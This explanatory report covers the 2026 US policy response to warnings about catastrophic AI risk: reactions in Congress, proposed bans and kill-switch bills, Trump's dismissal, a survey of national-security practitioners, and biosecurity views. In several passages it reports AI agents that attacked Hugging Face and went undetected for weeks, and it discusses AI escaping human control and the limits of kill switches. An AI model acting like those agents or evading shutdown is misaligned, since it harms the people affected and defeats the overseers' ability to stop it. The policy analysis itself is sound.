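Coxon's most striking claim was about what his colleagues believed, and two of them confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade, Common Dreams reported. That is at least a million times Andrew Ng's rough figure for the next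 hundred years. Hubinger's ten-year window runs well past Coxon's "end of the decade", so his estimate does not support Coxon's date.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, said people with these beliefs keep building AI because they have commercial incentives and think less responsible developers would otherwise build it first. Politicians who want to beat China make much the same argument about countries.

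Some sceptics think AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". He gave up his shares in Anthropic when the company was preparing to sell stock to the public, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though not that his warning was correct.

Four days after Coxon's posts, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development, both because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and that, "without the necessary guardrails", the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more. The quotations appear in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

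Amodei's 2023 forecast on biological weapons had a similar condition about guardrails. This time he predicted a digital disaster over a shorter period, with the damage measured in money rather than lives. OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Altman wanted the government's help mainly with international coordination.

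### How Congress reacted

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff because it drew in lawmakers who seldom argue forcefully about AI.

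Several things probably contributed. Tens of millions of voters had seen Coxon's warning, and people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Members of Congress could also point to the summer's break-ins as real events. The midterm elections were eight weeks away, so ignoring the warning was politically risky.

The dozens of members of Congress who reacted are a small share of the 535, and a member can call for action without believing that extinction is likely. The reviewer who searched every member's statements earlier in 2026 found about 20 who took AGI seriously. That review used a different test, so comparing the two figures cannot show how many members changed their minds.

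Bernie Sanders named the most specific dangers, and he had begun before Coxon resigned. In a press release on 3 September, his office pointed out that people had recently used AI to create new viruses, and said this showed that AI could help develop bioweapons that might kill tens of millions of people (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Later that month, Sanders spoke of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and told an interviewer that the danger from AI was "probably greater" than from nuclear weapons (CBS News, *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater" than nuclear weapons*).

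The virus argument is missing some steps, and the press release does not identify the viruses. In the best-known case, from 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Their work shows that AI can help design a working virus, which some sceptics had doubted. But the designers were experts with a good laboratory, and a virus that kills bacteria in a dish is very different from one that spreads between people.

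The Republicans who spoke up were less specific. Ted Cruz, who had joked a year earlier about preferring American killer robots to Chinese ones, went on *The View* and talked about legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican on the House committee on competition with China, wrote that Congress "cannot ignore the realities of AI", but also that "we need AI to flourish", and asked for careful policymaking. He had already introduced a House bill with Ted Lieu that would require a way for people to shut AI systems down, so he seems to be worried about systems that nobody can stop. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI and "what the future of the U.S. looks like", a phrase broad enough to cover both extinction and jobs.

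Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said the United States could strengthen AI safety without losing the AI race to China (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026)). Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had addressed the military danger before Coxon's posts, in a bill with Jack Reed. That bill supplied most of the AI language in the Senate's draft defence act.

Some members were unmoved. A senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender "I think he's wrong" about Coxon and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The member still supported a proposal by Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, for a special committee on AI, partly because the new committee could "do that work for me".

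Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency. The House had only four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill about data centres. Common Dreams quoted Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank, as saying that the Senate committee Cruz chairs had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months. Many Democrats talked about AI as something to take up in 2027 if they won a majority.

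### The Sanders–Casar ban

On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill has four main parts:

- Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence, permanently.
- Companies must pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has safety rules and a review process in place.
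- After that, companies must submit their plans before they develop an advanced system and get the department's approval before they release it.
- People who break the bans can go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means the government forces a company to dissolve.

Building superintelligence would be a serious crime under the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of it, defines superintelligence by two tests, and a system that meets either would be illegal. The first covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers any system that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

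News reports generally described the ban as covering AI that *exceeds* human ability, but the bill's word "match" sets a much lower bar, which fits what most people in the field call AGI. The bill also refers to "a broad range" of tasks rather than all of them. The strongest models on sale already match skilled people at many tasks, so a strict official could argue that the ban covers them now. Casar probably does not intend this, since he said the bill would not pause all AI and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. The sponsors would need a tighter definition to rule out that reading.

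The superintelligence ban proposed by Casar and Sanders deals more directly with pathogens than the other proposals in Congress that September. It would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban's scope would depend heavily on how much help counts as uplift. Anthropic's testers found in 2023 that models could fill in a few of the missing steps in a biological attack, though badly. If any help counts, the ban could cover nearly every capable general-purpose model. Limiting it to decisive help would require officials to find a way to measure that help.

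The bill addresses only some of the fears about weapons. It would ban any system able to overthrow the government and most systems able to seize a missile force by their own plan. But its definition of superintelligence would not cover a drone that picks its own targets or software that mistakes sunlight for missiles, because neither matches people across a broad range of tasks. Both could follow their instructions exactly and still kill people by mistake.

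Supporters included current employees of AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

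The usual objection to a pause is that China would continue developing AI. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and the bill would make similar agreements on superintelligence a goal of American foreign policy. But the American pause would take effect without them. Inspectors could count Soviet missiles, but a training run looks much like other work in a data centre, so an agreement on AI would need another way to detect cheating, perhaps by tracking the chips.

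### Kennedy's kill switch

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a much simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a "kill switch". The company, rather than the government, would decide when to use it. Kennedy's worst case was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better version of itself, and each new version does the same, until people can no longer control the result.

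On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

Paul objected mostly to the bill's scope. He said AI would soon be everywhere in the economy, and an open-ended rule could affect search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The next day he told reporters that regulating a whole industry from the Senate floor in a single day would be "crazy" (Fox News, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026)).

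The prescription example is fairly weak, because Kennedy's rule was for "advanced" models and a careful definition could leave out ordinary medical software. The complaint about procedure is harder to answer, because the Senate was about to impose a duty on a huge industry without hearing from anyone who would have to carry it out. Paul instead offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence and possible safeguards. Kennedy turned it down because he thought another study would mean more delay.

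A kill switch works best when an AI system runs only on its maker's computers and someone notices it misbehaving. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing in July, according to Sanders's office. A company won't use a kill switch until it knows there is a problem, and it can't switch off a copy that someone has already moved to other machines.

The switch would do very little about pathogens, because a person who asks a model for help has the answer within minutes and keeps it after the model is turned off. To prevent this kind of misuse, companies have to refuse the request or close the account, as Anthropic says it has done with some users.

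It might help if an AI system seized weapons while depending on servers that the company could shut down. But it would also revive the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, since every supplier of an advanced model would have to be able to cut the military off in the middle of an operation. Kennedy could exempt military systems, but those are the systems that worry people who fear AI could take control of weapons.

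### The Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar draft

Cruz said in September that he was writing a bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". A bill that the majority leader backs is much more likely to get a vote than one from Sanders, who is on the left wing of the minority party.

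Senators were also discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was doing so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This may be the bill that Cruz described, since his committee oversees the Commerce Department.

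A duty of care is more flexible than a ban. If a company's tests showed that a new model gives a beginner useful help with a dangerous virus, the company could add filters, restrict who can use that part of the model, or delay the release. It would then have to persuade the commerce secretary that it had done enough. But nobody has agreed on what "reasonable" care requires in a field where the testing methods are a few years old, and a company could meet the standard and still release something dangerous.

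Whether such a bill would address either of the two fears depends on what it counts as a catastrophe. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, serious harm by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. A federal law with a similar definition would cover AI-made pathogens and some kinds of weapons seizure. It would probably do little to regulate delegation by the Pentagon, because duties on developers don't govern how the military uses the systems it buys.

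Overriding state laws would please companies that do not want to follow fifty sets of rules. It would also remove protections such as California's, so people who care about catastrophic risk could reasonably oppose the bill if the federal duty were weak.

By 29 September the bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). As far as is publicly known, neither chamber had passed any of the three proposals by early December. Kennedy's had not advanced since Paul objected to it, the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and Cruz and his partners had not announced a finished text.

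Kennedy had predicted this, saying an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold (2026), *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Trump's reply

On 14 September President Trump answered the warnings in a series of social media posts. He wrote that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a "HOAX", and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He compared the people asking for guardrails to those who had warned about climate change, which he also calls a hoax.

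He made three arguments in the posts, and each deserves a hearing.

Trump claimed that the government could already deal with AI. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that his administration had stopped Anthropic from "doing bad, or potentially bad" things. A president does have some powers that require no new law, such as restricting exports, refusing to buy a product and prosecuting hackers. The administration had also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, which showed that it was willing to act against an AI company.

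But that approach relies on one person's judgement, and the next president might have worse judgement or less interest. The courts have also limited these powers, as Judge Lin did in the Anthropic case. In its campaign against Anthropic, the Pentagon punished a company for insisting on limits to AI weapons, so the campaign is a poor example of a president protecting people from dangerous AI.

Trump also found the companies' behaviour suspicious. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Andrew Ng had questioned the companies' motives too, but for the opposite reason. He thought rules would protect big companies from new competitors. The same rule cannot mainly do both. Industry leaders have wanted regulation before. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco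 under federal regulators, and its rivals complained that the law would lock in its lead. If Trump is right that strict rules would ruin AI companies, it is harder to explain why Amodei and Altman would ask for them insincerely.

His third argument was that only China was happy about the "conspiracy". At the UN General Assembly on 22 September he called AI a race that the United States was leading "by a lot", and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" it. Slowing down does have a drawback if China does not slow down too. But a large lead weakens the argument, because a country that is far ahead has room for some caution. The argument also holds only if whoever builds superintelligence will control it, which Coxon and Hubinger doubt.

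Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, gave Trump the most support from inside the industry. Huang has called the risks of AI overblown. Trump phoned him during a podcast interview on the day of the posts, and the two men agreed on speakerphone that there was too much alarm about AI. Huang knows the industry well, but he also has a financial interest in selling chips, and stocks slipped that morning at the prospect of a slower build-out. Huang and Amodei both have a stake in the debate through their companies, but that is no reason to ignore either of them.

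### The president on germs and the president on robots

Trump had sounded different a year earlier, when he told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that AI could do tremendous good but could also be dangerous. In the same speech, he said that reckless experiments abroad had caused a devastating pandemic and called on every country to stop developing biological weapons. He promised that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1975 treaty that bans them, by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

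The convention has never had inspectors. Countries negotiated a system of declarations and visits in the 1990s, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets. Trump did not explain how AI would solve this. One possibility is software that compares a country's declarations with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images, and flags discrepancies. People would still have to investigate, because the same tanks can grow a vaccine or a weapon. The accused country would also have to let them in.

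The speech presented AI mainly as the remedy. Trump's AI Action Plan, which the White House had published two months earlier, was more direct about AI as a cause, warning that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". The plan called for institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers, and for a way to enforce this instead of trusting suppliers' promises. It also called for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, and for government experts to test leading AI models for national-security risks, including help with biological weapons.

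In June 2026, Trump issued a fuller AI order of his own, more than 16 months after he revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight. It did not satisfy critics such as JB Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, who said in September that the country's only protections were still "completely voluntary".

These positions are mostly about different dangers. The 2025 speech and plan concern people who make a disease on purpose, possibly with AI's help, while the "hoax" posts concern AI that takes over the world by itself. Someone can take the first danger seriously and dismiss the second, and many biosecurity specialists worry much more about the first. In November, according to his treasury secretary, Trump agreed with Xi that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He could hold that view, too, without expecting AI to take over.

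The president's phrase "all other things bad" would include an AI-assisted pandemic, which his own plan treats as a real possibility. And if a strong president were the only guardrail AI needs, nobody would have to screen DNA orders or test models. He may have been exaggerating, as he often does, in which case the plan is a better guide to what his officials think about biology than a few angry posts. But officials also take their cues from the president, and those who want tougher biological testing of AI models now have to make that case to a man who has called the wider worry a hoax.

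It is unclear whether anything came of the UN proposal. Trump gave no budget, timetable or design for the verification system in 2025, and the treaty's more than 180 members could not adopt one quickly even if they all supported the idea. When he returned to the General Assembly a year later, he talked about winning the race with China in the AI remarks that Roll Call reported, and said he wanted to call the technology "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake".

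## What 111 national-security practitioners told a survey in 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published the survey *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) six days before Jacob Coxon's resignation alarmed Congress. The researchers asked 111 current and former national-security practitioners more than 70 questions about AI. The answers were confidential, so serving officials could give opinions they might not offer in public.

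The respondents took the dangers of AI seriously, but they worried more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much than about AI systems seizing weapons.

### Who answered

The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional contacts and people those contacts suggested, and offered $150 to anyone who finished the survey. It collected answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, mostly online, though 16 people answered in an interview.

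About 87 percent of the respondents had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years, and some still did. They included retired generals and former under secretaries. Of those with government experience:

- 47 percent had served in the Defense Department
- 36 percent in the State Department
- 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council
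- 21 percent in the intelligence agencies
- 17 percent in Congress, as members, staff or employees of its support agencies
- 13 percent in the Energy Department, 9 percent in Commerce and 6 percent in the FBI

Many had worked in several of these places, so the shares add up to far more than 100 percent.

"Practitioner" is a loose label for this group, since some respondents were academics or technical experts who had never served in government. More than half listed technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, compared with 35 percent who listed defence and weapons. Serving missile officers might answer quite differently.

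The respondents had also chosen to take part, and 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way. People who think AI is unimportant have little reason to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that they probably reached too many people who see AI as an important policy issue. Nobody can safely generalize from these 111 people to the whole American security establishment.

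The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, funded the survey and was a partner in the project. It also hosts a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The institute therefore has reason to welcome alarming results. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, advised on the questions, and two of its staff helped write the report. Some of the answers would also do little to help a campaign for such a ban. When respondents were asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed.

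Few earlier surveys can be compared with it. In March 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project, another think tank, approached 299 current and former security officials, and 86 took part, according to The Cipher Brief. The response rate was similar, but the questions were about how well the intelligence agencies had served them. In April 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells technology services to the government, polled more than 100 federal technology officials. ExecutiveBiz reported that 58 percent said their agencies were using or testing AI agents, and only 28 percent were highly confident of doing so securely. Those results concern ordinary computer security rather than catastrophe.

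The Institute for Security and Technology stopped collecting answers just before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said in the institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), that she was sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the results.

### Adversaries, speed and red lines

Seventy-two percent of the practitioners ranked misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, among the three greatest threats from AI to US national security. Automated disinformation came second, at 51 percent. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third, at 39 percent each.

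The 72 percent figure combines disease with hacking, so it does not show how many people were thinking of a pandemic. All the respondents also saw the options in the same order, which can make people more likely to choose those near the top.

Asked about AI in the military, 62 percent of respondents listed among their top three worries that AI could speed up operations until commanders can no longer keep up. Autonomous weapons that kill without a person's authorisation ranked second overall, and the loss of America's technological lead to an adversary's AI ranked third. In the first case, commanders could lose control even if the machines follow their orders perfectly, because events would move faster than the commanders can think.

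None of these leading answers describes a machine taking weapons from the people in charge of them. The closest is that people would gradually cede agency themselves. Among politicians, Mike Rounds's warning about "bad guys" making pandemics fits the respondents' first choice well, but Richard Blumenthal's picture of an AI developing a virus "on its own" does not.

The survey also included a list of possible red lines, meaning uses of AI that should be off limits whatever the benefits.

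| Proposed red line | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| People must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not control NC3 autonomously | 89% |
| AI must not start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation during operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
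| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The last two closely resemble the limits that Anthropic refused to drop in February. Only a narrow majority supported each, even though the respondents probably worry about AI more than most officials do. They were nearly unanimous about nuclear launches, but not about weapons in general.

### Twenty-five answers about biology

Only 25 people answered the optional questions on chemical and biological weapons. Most were specialists in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A third said AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon. Another 37 percent expected it to do so within two to three years, and 12 percent thought this was unlikely ever to happen.

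Dario Amodei's 2023 forecast had the same two-to-three-year timeframe, but it was about AI supplying all the missing knowledge for an attack. AI could meaningfully raise the risk long before that.

Of the 25 people in this group, 13 (52 percent) said AI favours attackers because it lowers the barriers to an attack faster than it improves defences. Another 24 percent saw a rough balance between attack and defence, 12 percent thought AI favours defenders, and 12 percent were unsure. If one of the 13 had answered differently, there would have been no majority.

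Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, speaking at the launch event, made the agreement about timing sound much stronger than it was. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes her as saying that 70 percent thought AI already increased the risk and 33 percent thought it would within two to three years, which adds up to 103 percent. The correct figure for "already" is 33 percent, and 70 percent is the total for "already" and "within two to three years" together.

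Hopkins also said she found more agreement in the survey than in most of her conversations with people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. That may still be true with the correct numbers. Security specialists may know more about who wants such weapons, while laboratory scientists know more about how often experiments fail.

In their written comments, most of the 25 accepted that AI can already design pathogens, but they disagreed about how much that matters. One respondent called custom pathogens "neat and exciting and scary" but thought that growing, storing and spreading them mattered far more. Another warned against assuming that AI's present limits would last.

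They also disagreed about the likely attacker. Some worried most about small groups that could not have tried to build such a weapon before. Others pointed to governments, which have the staff and facilities to produce one at scale.

The answer affects which defences are worth paying for. Screening DNA orders and having chatbots refuse dangerous requests could stop a small group that depends on commercial suppliers. These measures would hardly slow a government, which can make its own DNA and run its own AI models. Other countries can threaten to retaliate against a government's territory and leaders, but a small group willing to die may not care about retaliation.

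Early detection would help against both. When asked which use of AI would most reduce the threat, 36 percent chose monitoring for pathogens and giving early warning, which is close to what Rounds and Martin Heinrich proposed in the MedShield Act. Another 20 percent chose screening DNA orders, and 20 percent chose speeding up the development of medicines and vaccines.

### False warnings and automation bias

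Of the 42 people who answered the nuclear questions, half were concerned about bringing current or near-term AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including 29 percent who thought the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. Another 29 percent were neutral or had mixed views, and 21 percent were positive.

When asked to rank the risks, 62 percent of respondents put wrong or ambiguous warnings and recommendations from AI in their top three, and the same share included automation bias under time pressure. Just over half included the difficulty of seeing how an AI system reached its conclusion.

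Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's judgement. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the machine has not flagged it. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew of two. The Patriot system had classified the plane as an enemy missile, and the soldiers, who controlled the launch but had very little time to check, accepted the classification.

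Time pressure makes the bias worse because checking takes time. A duty officer with an hour can call a radar station and ask what its operators see, but one with two minutes may have only the machine's answer and its past record to rely on. One respondent said that language models do not base their answers on evidence, "so you have to check EVERYTHING they put out". Respondents trusted older, rule-based software more because engineers can trace how it reached a result.

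The respondents therefore most feared a nuclear war that nobody intended. They described a false warning during a crisis, a launch based on "errant data", and leaders too sure of an AI prediction about how an enemy would respond. An enemy could also deliberately feed the system false data. Some worried that a weaker nuclear state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike might build an automatic retaliation system, similar to the Soviet Union's Perimeter but cruder, and that the system might malfunction.

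The respondents mostly feared that a person would decide to launch on the advice of AI, a case the launch bans proposed in Congress do not cover. Blumenthal had imagined AI itself making the decision.

People outside the American security establishment share the concern. At UN talks in Geneva, participants worried that AI would leave less time for informed human judgement, and some warned of escalation if militaries used it in nuclear command systems, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) names AI in nuclear command, control and communications as the most serious long-term risk of military AI. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that human supervision of conventional weapons also turns into "rubber-stamping" under realistic conditions. That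 probably isn't true of every weapon, because an operator who supervises one slow drone has far more time than one who faces a swarm of missiles.

Officers can reduce automation bias by recording their own judgement before they see the machine's output, and crews can train with software designed to give some wrong answers. Recording a judgement first takes time, and there is little of it in a nuclear crisis. Too much of this training may lead officers to distrust the machine and ignore its warning of a real attack.

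The respondents who favoured AI in nuclear systems also had a reasonable case. Better monitoring with AI could detect a real attack sooner, or show that there was none, and either would give a president more time. Some thought AI could make arms-control agreements easier to verify. When asked how arms control should deal with AI in nuclear systems, 72 percent wanted confidence-building measures, such as countries telling each other how they use AI, and 62 percent wanted bans on specific uses. Only 26 percent supported relying on informal norms alone.

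### How likely they think loss of control is

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher.

The median respondent put the chance that AI would escape human control within ten years at 33 percent, but the Institute for Security and Technology's press release misreported this as 33 percent of respondents expecting it to happen. The share who thought it more likely than not must be between roughly a quarter and a half, because a quarter of the answers were 75 percent or higher and half were 33 percent or lower. Mauro reports that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen. That describes some of them, but the half who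 put the chance at 33 percent or lower thought it probably wouldn't happen.

It is also unclear how bad an event the respondents had in mind. The press release describes AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", while the full report refers only to AI operating outside human control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would arguably meet the report's description, but not the press release's, because people regained control of them.

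The numbers are much lower for the most severe outcomes. The survey defined a catastrophe as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. Forty percent of respondents gave this at least a 5 percent chance, and 26 percent gave it at least a 10 percent chance. Most put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 percent, far lower than Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within ten years.

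The two sets of answers look odd together. To be consistent, someone who gives loss of control a 33 percent chance and an AI catastrophe of any kind a 5 percent chance must think that at least 85 percent of the ways AI could escape control within ten years would not lead to 10 million deaths by 2050. That view is coherent if most failures would resemble the summer's break-ins. Respondents may also have answered each question separately without comparing the results, as people often do with small probabilities.

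The survey's most quoted result compares the risk people expect with the risk they would accept. Respondents were asked to name the highest chance of catastrophe that society should tolerate in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent of respondents set the limit below a 1 percent chance, 12 percent set it at 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

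Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 45 percent put the actual risk in a higher range than their limit, 16 percent put it in the same range and 39 percent put it lower. The institute's summary combines the first two groups and reports that 61 percent put the risk "at or above" their limit. That is 34 people, fewer than a third of everyone who took the survey. The full report also says in places that most respondents think the risk exceeds their limit, which is wrong because only 45 percent gave that answer.

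Even so, it is striking that 25 people with this much experience think their country is taking more risk than it should. Many of them have helped make decisions about such risks.

Respondents were evenly divided on whether reliable warning signs would appear before an AGI-like system arrived, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent sceptical. In written comments, several said the government had no procedure for acting on a warning sign. Others feared that officials would slowly lose oversight as they forgot what they had handed over to AI and lost the skills to take it back. Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits, and 48 percent said it depended entirely on how the system was set up.

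The respondents' median forecast for AGI was 2032. Most expected superintelligence to follow, but 20 said it never would, and several rejected both terms as marketing. One complained that AI companies keep claiming everything is possible while their models "fail drastically" in security work. Cybersecurity Dive highlighted the worry that a government relying on the industry's expertise may let the industry write its own rules.

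### The official threat assessments

The US intelligence agencies publish their own threat assessment every March, and AI has become more prominent in it. The foreword to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) covers drug cartels, terrorists, hackers and rival states, and does not mention AI. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies discussed Russia's use of AI on the battlefield and China's plan to become the most influential AI power by 2030 elsewhere in the 2025 assessment.

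A year later, AI had its own section in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). It was still not among the top concerns listed for the American homeland, which included organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers and weapons of mass destruction.

When the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, presented the assessment to senators, she came close to talking about loss of control. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) said that people must stay in control of AI and of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She also said that AI could help design weapons and that armies had already used it to influence targeting. She mentioned growing biological and chemical warfare capabilities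 separately and did not connect them with AI. Defense One noted that in 2024 the agencies had raised the possibility that AI could help develop new chemical weapons.

The assessments sound less alarming than the survey partly because they cover a shorter period. The agencies look mainly at the next year, while the survey's questions about catastrophe run to 2050. An official could expect no AI disaster in 2026 and still put the chance of one by 2050 at 10 percent. The agencies also follow the president's priorities. Gabbard told the senators that the order of topics came from the president's National Security Strategy.

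They also concentrate on foreign countries and groups. The risk that respondents ranked highest in the nuclear section was that an officer would believe a false alarm from software. When both the officer and the software are American, this is not a foreign threat, so it does not fit naturally in the assessment.

Politicians who oversee the agencies have used stronger words. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence warned in its *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) that a failure of imagination about AI and other new technologies could lead to a disaster like the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026). The review carries the names of senior members of both parties. The attacks killed 2,977 people, and the catastrophe in the survey would kill more than 3,000 times as many, so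 a practitioner could fully share the committee's fear and still answer that an AI catastrophe was very unlikely.

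## What biosecurity specialists say and what the tests found

Only 25 people answered the biology questions in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, and they disagreed about how much AI's ability to design a pathogen matters when somebody still has to make it. Biosecurity specialists disagree about this too. In several controlled trials so far, AI has helped people much more with written tasks than with laboratory work.

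### Which attacker to worry about

In June 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction released a report to President Biden on AI. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told GZERO in the interview *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI would "lower barriers to entry for all actors". But she said studying the subject had left her "more sanguine", partly because "the physical creation of these threats remains hard". Her office wanted to stop attackers at one of the many steps between an idea and a weapon.

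Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also thought a lack of laboratory skill would hold back amateurs. He told The Cipher Brief in late 2024 that an untrained person making a pandemic virus with AI was not his "dominant concern today". He worried more about governments with secret weapons programmes, which could give the same tools to trained scientists. He also feared accidents, because a well-meaning researcher might build a new virus to test an AI model's prediction that it would be very dangerous.

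Inglesby did not expect the skill barrier to last. Some companies run "cloud laboratories", where customers order experiments online and robots increasingly do the work. He said these laboratories could not yet do the hardest virus work but would eventually be able to.

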